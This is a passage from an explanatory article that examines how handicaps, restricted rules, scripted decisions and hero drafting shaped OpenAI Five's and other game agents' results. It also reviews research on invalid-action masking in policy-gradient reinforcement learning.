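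Jaderberg and colleagues then impaired the agents' ability to fire, without retraining them, and had them play a team of scripted bots. The agents won less often as their accuracy fell. At about human accuracy they still won more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was similar to the human players'. Slowing their successful tags made no difference up to an average of 375 ms, but at 448 ms their win rate dropped to 85 per cent. A similar plateau would explain why OpenAI saw no change between 80 and 200 ms.

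The experiment shows that aim was only part of the agents' strength. It does not show how well they would play with fully human limits. Their win rate had begun to drop by 448 ms, well short of the 627 ms that people needed. The opponents were scripted bots, and human players might have exploited the agents' slowness more. On the other hand, the agents had learned their tactics while hitting four shots in five and had no chance to learn new ones suited to poorer aim. Retraining them with the handicap might have recovered some of the lost wins and would have shown whether they came to play differently.

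The unimpaired agents had quick reactions and good aim, but people could still beat them by learning their routes. Two professional game testers, playing as a team on one fixed map, won consistently after six hours of practice. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed with every game, as it had in the agents' training, the testers won only a quarter of the time.

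The Register reported that in Dota 2, OpenAI Five could calculate the exact range of its attacks, which human players have to judge by eye. Berner and colleagues observed that the agent seemed to judge precisely when a badly injured hero could risk attacking, where people tend to be cautious. This may come partly from good judgement and partly from reading exact health and position values. A longer reaction delay would not remove either advantage.

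### Modelling human error

A handicap would be most like a human's if it varied with the situation. In their 2025 survey, Świechowski and Ślęzak treat reaction time as one of several biological constraints, alongside limited attention, imperfect memory and uncertain hearing. They describe an earlier agent whose designers gave it four human weaknesses: delay, mistakes with the controls, tiredness, and confusion when many enemies suddenly surround it. The confusion directly addresses surprise, and the tiredness is a limit that the aggressive Blade & Soul agent did not have.

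Designers would also need a way to check that the agent's reactions are humanlike. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network on records of play from a tactical war game to tell people from bots. It reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.92, against 0.58 for an earlier method. They did not use it to examine timing, but the same approach could show whether an agent's pattern of delays and mistakes passes for a person's, which its average delay cannot show.

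AlphaStar's published replays would allow a simpler test. Each time an enemy unit comes into view, someone could measure how long the agent or its human opponent took to give a first relevant order. Comparing these times across quiet periods, ongoing fights and simultaneous attacks would show whether the agent slowed down in the same situations as people. It would also show how often AlphaStar responded in under 200 ms, which Firoiu and colleagues regard as beyond any human player.

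## What did OpenAI Five's restricted game leave out?

The reaction delay handicapped only the agent, but most of OpenAI's other rules changed the game for both teams. OpenAI relaxed many of these rules between June 2018 and April 2019 while it continued training the same agent.

### From five heroes to seventeen

When OpenAI introduced OpenAI Five in June 2018, both teams had to play the same five heroes of the 113 then in Dota 2 (OpenAI, 2018). The rules banned several important parts of the game and gave each team five couriers, flying units that carry items from the shop to the heroes, instead of the usual one. OpenAI said most of the restrictions were there because it had not yet built those parts of the game into its system.

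| Matches | Heroes | Couriers per team | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | The same five on both sides | Five, invulnerable | Wards, Roshan, invisibility, illusions, summoned units, several items |
| 5 and 9 August 2018 | Pool of 18 | Five, invulnerable | Illusions, summoned units, a few items |
| 22 and 23 August 2018 | Pool of 18, line-ups fixed in advance | One, which can die | Illusions, summoned units, a few items |
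| April 2019 | Pool of 17 | One, which can die | Items that let a player control extra units |

With mirrored line-ups, the agent had only one match-up to learn, and human teams could not gain an edge before the match by picking heroes to counter the other side's. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the game very different from elite play, where teams take turns choosing from over 100 heroes.

The restricted game left out wards, small devices that reveal the area around them. Smerity, in *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*, compares them to spy cameras hidden in a forest or in the enemy's base. Without wards, the agent did not have to learn which distant places were worth watching, and human players had fewer ways to see an attack coming or prepare an ambush.

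Roshan is a powerful monster that usually takes most of a team to kill. It drops the Aegis, an item that brings a hero back to life on the spot, but the fight takes place in a pit with one exit, where the enemy can trap the team. Removing Roshan therefore removed one of the game's riskiest group decisions, which was also hard for the agent to learn. Berner and colleagues explain that early in training the heroes were far too weak to kill Roshan, so the agent learned never to go near it. To correct this, they gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, sometimes almost none.

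The June rules also banned Boots of Travel, which let a hero teleport to any friendly unit. Smerity describes how players use them to get behind enemy lines and destroy buildings while the opposing team is busy elsewhere. The item works well against a team that attacks with all five heroes together, as OpenAI Five tended to do.

OpenAI restored wards, Roshan and invisibility for a public match on 5 August 2018. According to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, human players repeatedly escaped by turning invisible, and the agent often put its wards in useless spots. OpenAI had already traced part of the ward problem to a single network output that chose both where to walk and where to place a ward, so heroes tended to drop wards in the direction they were walking. The team split the output in two. The agent would have had these weaknesses in June too, but the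 June rules gave opponents no way to exploit them.

OpenAI never restored illusions, which are copies of a hero that a player can send into battle and that opponents must tell apart from the real one. Merlini, one of the players who lost on 5 August, told PC Gamer that their absence helped the agent because it never had to work out whether a target was real. The players first assumed that OpenAI had banned illusions for this reason, but later learned that the developers thought the agent would control several units too perfectly for people to cope with. Berner and colleagues give the reason as engineering effort. The two explanations are compatible, but it is unclear whom the ban favoured, because it removed both a trick that might have fooled the agent and units that the agent might have controlled better than any person.

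### Five couriers that could not die

In a normal game, a team shares one courier, and the enemy can kill it. The early OpenAI Five matches gave every hero a personal courier that nobody could kill, so the agent never had to protect a courier or decide whose items to deliver first.

OpenAI foresaw that players could abuse the invulnerable flying couriers, and its published rules for the August match included "no exploiting them by scouting or tanking". Players could not use couriers to look for enemies or to absorb damage meant for heroes. The rule did not stop couriers from delivering items, including ones that restore health.

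OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to the extra couriers, which constantly delivered healing items. Heroes kept attacking towards the enemy base instead of going home to heal. Self-play rewarded this style because it suited a game with five couriers, the only kind the agent had trained on.

MoonMeander, another of the beaten players, told PC Gamer that he was about to kill a hero when its courier arrived with a healing salve, which the hero used at once. "No way a human could have done that," he said. The play was partly the work of OpenAI's programmers, who had written a script to control the courier. The agent could therefore concentrate on its hero, whereas a human player had to manage both.

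Many spectators complained that the couriers made the matches unlike real Dota. An anonymous commenter on the Dota statistics site Dotabuff (2018) wrote that the agent's heroes healed constantly and overpowered opponents individually, without needing to make team decisions. One such comment is weak evidence, but OpenAI's account of the playing style is consistent with the first half of the comment.

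OpenAI Five used its couriers as intended, and the human team also had five. AlphaStar's bursts of actions in January 2019, by contrast, stayed within a limit but defeated its purpose. OpenAI Five's advantage came from a change to the game that made couriers far stronger. It had learned to use them over thousands of years of simulated practice, while professionals had only a few matches to adjust.

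OpenAI switched to a single mortal courier on 18 August, four days before its first match at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. The writer gwern, summarising observers' comments on that match, wrote that the agent seemed less aggressive and went for Roshan twice. Another commenter in the discussion said the human team killed the courier a few times. These are impressions of one match, but they fit OpenAI's explanation for the aggressive style.

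### What OpenAI scripted

Learned behaviour accounted for only part of what OpenAI Five did. Berner and colleagues list four kinds of decision that hand-written rules still made in the final version:

- **Abilities.** Each hero improved its spells in a fixed order.
- **Purchases.** Each hero bought equipment in a fixed order, and the script replaced healing items and other consumables as the hero used them up.
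- **Inventory.** A hero can carry nine items but use only six at a time, and a simple rule kept roughly the most valuable ones in use.
- **The courier.** A script decided when it flew and what it carried.

Until December 2018 a script also decided when a dead hero should pay gold to return immediately, which players call buyback.

Scripted item purchases spared the agent some long-term planning. A professional chooses equipment partly to counter the opponents' heroes, and a good choice may take many minutes to help. OpenAI Five instead followed a list its developers had carefully compiled, which also brought in human knowledge. OpenAI says that the agent learned without human games, which is true of the network's training with one small exception. The team varied the purchases at random so that the agent would learn to face unusual equipment, and it drew the added items from those that people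 usually buy for each hero.

The scripts also limited the agent, because they followed a fixed list whatever the enemy did. Berner and colleagues thought the agent could eventually have played better without them, but saw no need to remove them once it was beating the best human players. When the team first let the network decide on buybacks, its choices were worse than the script's, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buybacks. The team then phased in the change over a growing share of training games. Taking choices away from the agent made learning easier, as it did with AlphaStar's action cap.

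### Everything in view

Like the first AlphaStar agents, OpenAI Five had no camera to move, and at each step it received details of up to 189 units. Greg Brockman defended this to The Register, saying that people have a minimap and keys for jumping to particular units, so knowing the full state of the game is a basic skill. These aids make checking faster, but a person still has to choose what to check.

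The advantage was probably greatest when the agent had to decide whether to fight. Fogged, who played on 5 August, told PC Gamer that human teams hesitate while working out which side is stronger, whereas the agent "would just instantly know". Comparing ten heroes' health, equipment and remaining spells takes a person several seconds and the agent a fraction of one. The agent's five networks, one for each hero, also received almost identical data, so no hero had to tell another what it had seen. High click rates played little part, since OpenAI measured the agent in June 2018 at 150 to 170 actions per minute, well below what professional StarCraft players reach.

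The agent's data also left out some things that people see on screen. Until shortly before June 2018, it could not see the areas where one hero's shells were falling, so it learned to walk out of them when its health dropped. Berner and colleagues did not believe that such differences significantly biased comparisons with people, but they reported no experiment to test this, such as hiding distant units unless the agent chose to look at them.

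Berner and colleagues also report in their list of changes to the system that on 18 August 2018, the day of the courier change, the team removed what it called "cheating" observations. They do not explain what these were, though they state that they took care to give the agent only information available to a human player. If the earlier agent received information its opponents could not see, it won on 5 August with an advantage that nobody disclosed at the time.

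### How many heroes could the agent learn?

The final pool of 17 heroes was the largest remaining restriction. OpenAI had two kinds of evidence about the drawbacks of a larger pool, and they suggest different conclusions.

In the first experiment, Berner and colleagues trained new agents from scratch with pools of different sizes, up to 80 heroes, and drew the teams for each training game at random from the pool. They tested every agent in games that used only the five heroes common to all the pools. Training with 80 heroes had a "speedup" of about 0.8 relative to training with the usual 17 heroes. Berner and colleagues took this to mean about 20 per cent more training time, but they define speedup as the baseline's training time divided by the new agent's, so the increase is about 25 per cent (1/0.8 = 1.25).

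Both figures are surprisingly small. With 80 heroes in the pool, a given hero appears on a given team in only 6 per cent of games, compared with 29 per cent when the pool has 17. The agent therefore had about a fifth as much practice with each of the five test heroes, but it learned to play them nearly as quickly as it did with the pool of 17. Much of what it learned with one hero must have helped it with others.

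But the test did not measure how well the agent played as or against the other 75 heroes. It also covered only the early part of training, when an agent is learning skills that every hero needs, such as collecting gold and retreating when hurt. The details that distinguish one hero from another probably matter more at professional level. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that the slowdown might grow later in training.

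After The International, OpenAI also spent several weeks training the main agent with up to 25 heroes. It reported that those heroes reached a match-making rating of about 5,000, which is better than about 95 per cent of players but well short of professional level. They were still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match against OG. OpenAI had not investigated why, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the method of choosing training opponents might not suit a larger pool of heroes, or that new heroes needed more time to catch up with old ones.

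The last suggestion could reconcile the two results. The 80-hero agent learned all its heroes at once, against opponents that were equally bad at them. The main agent had to learn new heroes against opponents that already played the old ones at a professional level, so it would have lost most of its early attempts. If this was the main obstacle, training from scratch with a large pool would have avoided it.

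OpenAI had the resources to train an agent with 80 heroes. In mid-2019 it trained a second agent from scratch under the final rules. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation spent on the first agent, and the new agent won over 98 per cent of its games against the old one. If the estimated 25 per cent slowdown held throughout training, a similar run with 80 heroes would have taken about two and a half months. Berner and colleagues did not report one, so their hypothesis that an agent trained with 80 heroes would reach a similar level remains untested.

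Some heroes were also harder for the agent than others. Earthshaker can raise a long ridge of rock that blocks movement, and the agent had trouble with the ridge's geometry, so Earthshaker did worse than other heroes in training. On 5 August a human player trapped one of the agent's heroes behind such a ridge, and the hero stood still until it died. OpenAI also dropped Lich when a game update changed his abilities, reducing the pool from 18 heroes to 17. The full game has many heroes with unusual abilities, including some who control several units, so the missing 100 may well have been harder on average than the 17.

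### Choosing heroes by calculation

The small hero pool gave OpenAI an unusually good way to handle the draft, when teams take turns choosing heroes before a match. The agent learned only to play with randomly assigned heroes. But its network also estimated its chance of winning, and in the opening seconds of a game that estimate depends mainly on which heroes are on each side.

With 17 heroes, a team can choose its five in 6,188 ways, and the other team can choose from the remaining 12 in 792 ways. Multiplying them gives 4,900,896 possible match-ups. OpenAI ran the network on the start of every one and stored the estimates. It could then work backwards from the completed line-ups. If V(d) is the value of a partly finished draft d, and d + h is the same draft after someone picks hero h, then:

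- V(d) is the estimated chance of winning, if the draft is complete;
- V(d) is the largest V(d + h) over the available heroes, if it is the agent's turn;
- V(d) is the smallest V(d + h), if it is the opponent's turn.

The program always picked the hero that led to the best outcome if the opponent replied as well as possible. Chess programs use the same method, called minimax, but this program could search all the way to the end of the draft.

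With 117 heroes there would be about 2.2 × 10^16 match-ups, some 4.6 billion times as many as in the restricted game. Rating them all at a million a second would take about 700 years. OpenAI would have had to estimate the value of drafts without checking every line-up, perhaps by training a separate drafting agent, which Berner and colleagues thought they could probably do.

Human teams had no comparable knowledge. Professionals know which heroes work well together in the full game, but a pool of 17 leaves out some of those combinations and the usual counters to others. Gwern quotes Brockman as saying after The International that the professionals were not familiar with the best strategies for this pool.

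The effect was visible on 5 August 2018, when OpenAI (2018) first used an earlier version of the method, with 18 heroes and 11 million match-ups. After the first draft, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 95 per cent, although human observers thought the sides looked even, and it won in under 22 minutes. It won the second game after an estimate of 76.2 per cent. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes, and they deliberately chose badly. The agent estimated its chance at 2.9 per cent and lost.

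Three games cannot show that the estimates were accurate, but they suggest that the draft could decide a match between these sides. The estimates also came from games the agent played against itself, so they measure how strong a line-up is when the agent plays it. Berner and colleagues mention, for example, that people play the hero Riki very differently from the agent. Human opponents might therefore do better than the agent predicted with a line-up it rated as hopeless.

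### The matches and their conditions

| Date | Opponent | Agent's wins–losses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience members | 4–0 | Same five heroes on both sides, five couriers |
| 5 August 2018 | Five very strong players, four of them former or current professionals | 2–1 | Two drafted games, then one with heroes chosen by the audience; five couriers |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Drafted, five couriers |
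| 22 and 23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | Line-ups fixed in advance, one courier |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Two fixed line-ups, one draft |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | One fixed line-up, one draft, two games with the same heroes on both sides |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Two drafts, one "reverse" draft |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted |

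The agent did best against opponents who had not met it before. It took 17 minutes to win its first game against Team Secret, which was ranked fourth in the professional circuit at the time, but lost the next two. In a tweet reproduced in The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018), Brockman said that Secret had needed the first game to adjust to the agent's style. He added that several non-professional teams had beaten it the following week. Berner and colleagues list only the high-profile matches, so their table leaves out those defeats.

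At The International, the agent lost both games after staying competitive for the first 20 to 35 minutes. OpenAI did not think the courier change was responsible, and the earlier losses to Team Secret, which came under the old courier rule, support that. But OpenAI had expected the change to weaken the agent for a while, and four days was little time to recover. The agent also faced stronger opponents than on 5 August and could not draft its own heroes. In the same week, OpenAI moved to a new version of Dota and repeatedly adjusted the training settings by hand. The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) reports that after the first defeat it also cut the rewards for actions such as killing heroes so that the agent would focus on winning. With so many changes at once, the two losses cannot show how much any one rule mattered.

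The agent won all 12 listed games after that. The rules had barely changed since August, and the few changes mostly added items, so easier conditions do not explain the improvement. OpenAI attributed it to eight times as much training computation, and its April agent won 99.9 per cent of games against the August version.

The drafting advantage does not fully explain these wins either. In five of the 12 games, the heroes were fixed in advance or identical on both sides. The agent won all five, but they were against Team Lithium and SG Esports. The world champions, OG, always faced a drafted line-up. In the first game against OG, the agent's estimate of its chances rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent after OG's first pick, and two later picks raised it further. The estimate assumes equally skilled sides, so the agent would have been a clear favourite even if OG had played equally well after the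 draft.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG opened with an unorthodox line-up and early ambushes, meant to exploit the agent's supposed weaknesses. The ambushes worked briefly, and the agent lost several heroes about five minutes in. It recovered, and at 18 minutes it killed three of OG's heroes in a row and estimated its chance of winning at 95 per cent. OG lost that game in 38 minutes and the next in 21. With only two games, they had little chance to learn from their mistakes as Team Secret had.

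OpenAI then let the public look for weaknesses in the agent from 18 to 21 April 2019. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4 per cent, against 3,193 teams. Irpan (2019) had expected somebody to find an unconventional strategy that the agent could not handle, and thought every professional team would want to try.

The 99.4 per cent win rate includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Many players quit when they were losing, and some quit straight after a bad draft, before the game began. Without the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. The win rate changes little, but about two games in five never reached a normal end. GamesBeat reported the 99.4 per cent rate with the 4,075 wins, although that rate includes the abandoned games.

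The agent lost 42 games to 29 teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten of those games. If every team had the same 1 per cent chance in each game, a team would need about a thousand games to win ten, far more than anyone could play in four days. That team must have been much stronger than the rest or found a strategy that worked repeatedly. GamesBeat reports that the teams with at least one win won 24 per cent of their games. This figure is somewhat inflated because it leaves out equally good teams that happened to win nothing, but it still suggests that a small number of teams could beat the agent fairly regularly.

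OpenAI Five played the 17-hero version better than almost any human team, and long training by self-play was enough to teach its five networks to fight together and accept short-term losses for later gains. The restrictions did not remove those challenges, since games still lasted tens of minutes and much of the map stayed hidden. The claim that it had learned to plan a whole match is weaker, because scripts chose the equipment and a calculation over stored estimates chose the heroes.

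No recorded result shows that the agent could have beaten professionals at the full game, and the trial with 25 heroes suggests that it could not have done so in April 2019. The agent's training pool never exceeded 25 heroes, so a professional team with a free choice could have picked five that were absent from its training.

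## What does masking invalid actions do to what an agent learns?

OpenAI's hero pool restricted a match before it began, whereas an invalid-action mask limits the actions the agent can choose from at each step. DeepMind's StarCraft agents and OpenAI Five both used masks, but their developers wrote only a few sentences about the technique. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, worked out how a mask affects training and then measured the effect.

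### From scores to probabilities

A policy network does not output probabilities directly. It gives each action i a score lᵢ, known as a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

π(i) = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(lₙ)).

Softmax converts action scores into probabilities that add up to one, and a higher score gives a higher probability. Before that, the mask replaces the score of every unavailable action with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so softmax divides all the probability among the available actions.

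Training then adjusts the scores to raise or lower the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, depending on the result. The gradient of that logarithm with respect to each score is 1 − π(i) for the action the agent took and −π(i) for every other action. In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions each have a score of 1, action 3 is unavailable, and the agent takes action 1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
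|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Gradient without a mask | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Probability with a mask | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Gradient with a mask | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |

Without a mask, a good result from action 1 lowers the score of action 3, an invalid action, even though the agent has learned nothing about action 3. A mask stops the agent from choosing action 3 and also sets the gradient for that action to zero, so that moment of play doesn't change its score.

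Huang and Ontañón argue that policy-gradient training remains valid with a mask, even though the mask is ordinary code outside the network. The theorem behind this training assumes that the agent's probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters. Huang and Ontañón treat the mask as part of the policy. In any one situation, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations have a derivative (one and zero). The masked probabilities are therefore differentiable too, and the theorem applies to them even though the mask changes from one situation to the next.

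The proof shows that training follows the correct gradient for the masked policy. It would hold even if the mask itself were wrong, and it does not cover how the network would behave without the mask.

### Masks against penalties

The common alternative to masking is to let the agent choose any action and subtract a small reward for each invalid one. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had a base and a worker, and earned +1 for collecting a load of resources and +1 for bringing it home. A game lasted at most 200 steps, and the opposing units never moved.

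For every action, the agent had to choose the map square of the unit that would carry it out. The agent usually had two units, so a random choice found one of them 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4 by 4 map and 0.35 per cent on a 24 by 24 map. The mask covered this choice and the choice of a target to attack, but not the rest of the order, so a masked agent could still tell a worker to do something impossible.

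The table gives the score at the end of training, averaged over four runs. The penalty column shows the best result from four penalty sizes (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1).

| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Trained with a mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents found their first reward within 0.1 per cent of the training time on every map. On the larger maps, the penalised agents found one after 0.4 to 3.4 per cent of the time but failed to build on it. With one exception, the penalised agents ended up almost never choosing a square without a usable unit, but on the larger maps they also almost never harvested anything, having learned little except to avoid the penalty. Even on the smallest map, agents given a penalty of 1 earned no reward, while those given a penalty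 of 0.01 solved the task.

Programmers can easily apply masking only partly, using the mask to choose actions but not to calculate the gradient. Huang and Ontañón also tested this "naive" version. It scored at least as well as proper masking on the three smaller maps, and on the smallest the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But the policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map the agent needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, against 18 per cent with proper masking.

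Harvesting with a motionless opponent is a small part of a strategy game. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) tested masking in StarCraft II itself, using four short exercises. When an agent without a mask chose an unavailable action, nothing happened and it received no penalty. Masking was crucial in an exercise about producing as many soldiers as possible, helped considerably in one about gathering minerals and gas, and made no difference in two that involved only steering a few soldiers.

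The likely reason for this split is how often the important actions are available. A soldier can nearly always move, but training one requires a barracks, and building a barracks requires enough minerals. An agent without a mask will therefore mostly try to train soldiers or build barracks when it can't.

### Learning to avoid an action too early

An agent trained without a mask wastes attempts on invalid actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that such an agent also learns to avoid actions in situations it has never seen.

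Their example is a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" works only on the staircase. It achieves nothing in the corridor, so training keeps lowering the action's score there. The same network parameters produce the scores for every situation, so the score for descending falls at the staircase too. By the time the agent gets there, it hardly ever tries the one action it needs.

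To make this exact, Zabounidis and colleagues assume that the network describes each situation s by a list of numbers φ(s), its features, and that the score of action a is the product φ(s)·w_a, where w_a is a list of weights for that action. Let s* be a situation that the agent has not yet reached and in which a would work. At the start, all n actions are equally likely. The theorem needs two conditions:

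- In every situation the agent has visited, a is invalid and worse than the best valid action.
- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited situations, so that φ(s*)·E[c(s) φ(s)] is positive.

Here E is the average over visited situations, and c(s) is the probability of choosing a in s multiplied by how much worse a is than the agent's average choice there. A training step of size η then lowers the score of a at s* by

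κ = η φ(s*)·E[c(s) φ(s)].

If K is the sum of these reductions over T steps, the probability of a at s* is at most e^(−K)/n.

The bound holds because each update to a softmax policy changes the scores at s* by amounts that add up to zero, so their average stays the same. For a fixed average score, the sum of the exponentials is smallest when all the scores are equal, as they were at the start. The denominator of the softmax formula therefore cannot fall below its starting value, while the numerator for a has shrunk by a factor of e^K. With 43 actions and K = 5, the probability of a drops from 2.3 per cent to at most 0.016 per cent.

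Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as growing exponentially with training steps, which is stronger than the formula supports. The exponent is K, which need not grow in proportion to T. Each reduction depends on how often the agent still chooses a, so the reductions shrink as the agent gives the action up. If all situations had identical features and a was never worse by more than some fixed amount, K could grow only as fast as the logarithm of T. The bound would then fall no faster than 1/T, which is still very small after millions of steps.

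Designers often add entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which stops the probability of action a from falling too low. It also keeps the agent trying invalid actions in other states. A mask removes the need for this compromise, because the gradient for an unavailable action is zero.

The researchers then looked for the effect in two games. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and descends through the floors of a dungeon. Corridor-5 is a small dungeon task with 11 actions and closed doors.

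In Craftax without a mask, the probability of descending while on a staircase fell from 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million frames. In Corridor-5, the probability of opening a door when next to one fell from 9 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. When these actions were available, masked agents chose them at rates ranging from about half the time to nearly always.

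The final scores were much closer than these figures suggest. In Craftax, the masked agents scored 4 to 13 per cent higher than the unmasked ones across three types of network. In an easier version of the game the differences were smaller, and with one network the unmasked agent scored slightly higher. Suppression in these games mostly delayed learning, and the unmasked agents caught up once they had reached enough staircases.

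This may help explain why the penalised agents in μRTS did so badly. They trained for only 500,000 steps, which may have been too few for them to recover. But the games and networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### When the mask comes off

Huang and Ontañón were fairly encouraged by the results of removing the mask after training. The agents kept 43 to 84 per cent of their score, although they wasted many actions. On the 16 by 16 map, they chose a square with no usable unit in about 165 of the 200 actions in a game.

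Zabounidis and colleagues found instead that masked agents' scores collapsed when the mask was removed, falling from between 30 and 46 points to −0.9 in Craftax and from nearly perfect to between 0.1 and 0.3 in Corridor-5. With a mask, the network does not need to tell a staircase from a corridor, because the agent can descend only when descending works. The researchers measured this by comparing the network's features in situations where an action was valid with those where it was not, and found a correlation of 0.8 or higher in masked agents.

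The two studies also defined "invalid" differently. In μRTS the mask covered only the choice of units, and a wrong choice wasted at most one step. Zabounidis and colleagues also count an action as invalid if it is unsafe, such as walking into lava. An agent that never had to learn to avoid lava may well walk into it once the mask is removed, which would explain a score below zero. They did not test the masking of unsafe actions separately from the rest of the mask.

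Their remedy is to train the network to predict which actions are valid, as an extra task alongside playing, and to use those predictions in place of the mask at test time. In Craftax, the best version scored 43.2 with its own predictions and 48.8 with the true mask, a drop of 11 per cent. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2 per cent because they compare the 43.2 with the score of an agent trained without any mask, which was 43.9.

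Agents like AlphaStar and OpenAI Five can avoid this problem because the game software can always identify valid orders, so the mask can stay on. Errors in the mask can still affect them.

### OpenAI Five's action filters

OpenAI Five picked a primary action, such as moving, attacking or using a particular spell, and then up to three parameters: one of four frames on which to act, one of 189 units to target, and one of 81 points on a grid around the target or the hero. With a maximum of 30 primary actions, this gives 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations.

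Hand-written filters usually left OpenAI Five about eight of the 30 primary actions. Berner and colleagues did not filter targets this way. If the agent aimed a spell at a unit that could not receive it, the game treated the choice as doing nothing. The agent had to learn from experience which targets suited which spells, much like the unmasked agents in the StarCraft exercises.

The team did mask action parameters during training, but for a different purpose. The network outputs a value for every parameter at every step, even those the chosen action doesn't use. For example, a hero using an item on itself does not need a point on the grid. Crediting that random point for whatever happened next would add only noise to the gradient, so the team left unused parameters out of the calculation.

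Rare actions were still a problem. At first the network used one output to choose the target unit for every kind of action. That output became very good at aiming spells in fights, but teleporting across the map is much rarer and needs different targets, and the learning signal from other actions would have drowned out the signal from teleporting. The team gave teleporting its own output.

When OpenAI moved a decision from a script to the network, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use the new action. It then missed the few situations in which the action would have helped, and it could lose other skills that depended on that action.

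This looks like the suppression that Zabounidis and colleagues describe, but their theorem covers actions that the game does not allow. OpenAI's new actions could be legal and still usually be bad choices, and a mask based only on the game's rules would not protect those. A designer could protect them by masking each one whenever it looks unhelpful, but the mask would then depend on the designer's judgement.

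### Rules and opinions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), a study of software that shortens the list of options for human decision makers, describes masks as excluding actions that are "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe". The game's rules determine only which actions are unavailable. Someone has to judge which are irrelevant or unsafe, and that judgment can be wrong.

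OpenAI Five's filters hid spells that were still recharging, which only enforced a rule, since the game would refuse the order anyway. They also hid spells that had no valid target nearby, which can reflect a judgment about good play instead of a rule. A Dota player might cast a spell into an unseen area where an enemy may be hiding, or order a hero to walk up to a distant enemy and cast on arrival. Berner and colleagues describe the filters only in general terms, without giving the distance that counted as nearby or the spells it applied to, so it is unclear whether the filters hid any plays like these.

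If the filters wrongly hid a play, training could not have revealed the mistake. The agent would never have tried the play, and the gradient for it would have been zero. Its opponents would not have tried it either, because in self-play they were copies of the agent with the same filters. The agent would have been unprepared for a human opponent who used it.

Opinion masks can still be very useful. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested them on business problems. In one, an agent had to keep a building's electricity use below a limit of 1.24 by turning off the air conditioning, which it could do only three times a day. Without a mask, it failed on all 100 test days. When a mask allowed it to turn off the air conditioning only if the forecast was at least 1.20, it succeeded every time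 with perfect forecasts and 34 per cent of the time with the least reliable ones. That threshold is so close to the limit that the mask supplied much of the solution.

In another of their problems, an opinion mask did harm. The agent had to decide how much stock to order, and paid 1 for each unsold item in each period and either 1 or 4 for each sale it lost by running out. The masks were based on a well-known rule of thumb for ordering enough to bring the stock, including deliveries on the way, up to a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders close to that amount, and the other allowed only orders at least as large. The table shows the average cost, so lower is better.

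| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | The two masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.11 | 2.19 and 2.20 |
| 1 | Varying | 3.27 | 3.56 and 3.79 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.33 | 5.06 and 5.16 |
| 4 | Varying | 8.31 | 7.93 and 8.11 |

The rule of thumb behind the mask gets closer to the best possible policy as lost sales become more expensive. When lost sales were cheap, the rule was wrong often enough that the masked agents did up to 16 per cent worse than unmasked ones. The same mask helped in another version of the problem, and only the comparison with an unmasked agent showed the difference.

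Removing an action for the whole game also builds in the designer's opinion, but more crudely. Kanervisto and colleagues found that agents in Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, learned more slowly if they could walk backwards, probably because random backward steps cancelled out their forward ones. In the shooting game Doom, extra buttons improved the results in the harder scenarios. They recommend starting with only the necessary actions and adding the others once the agent can learn. OpenAI did roughly this, and its experience suggests that adding actions later can go wrong.

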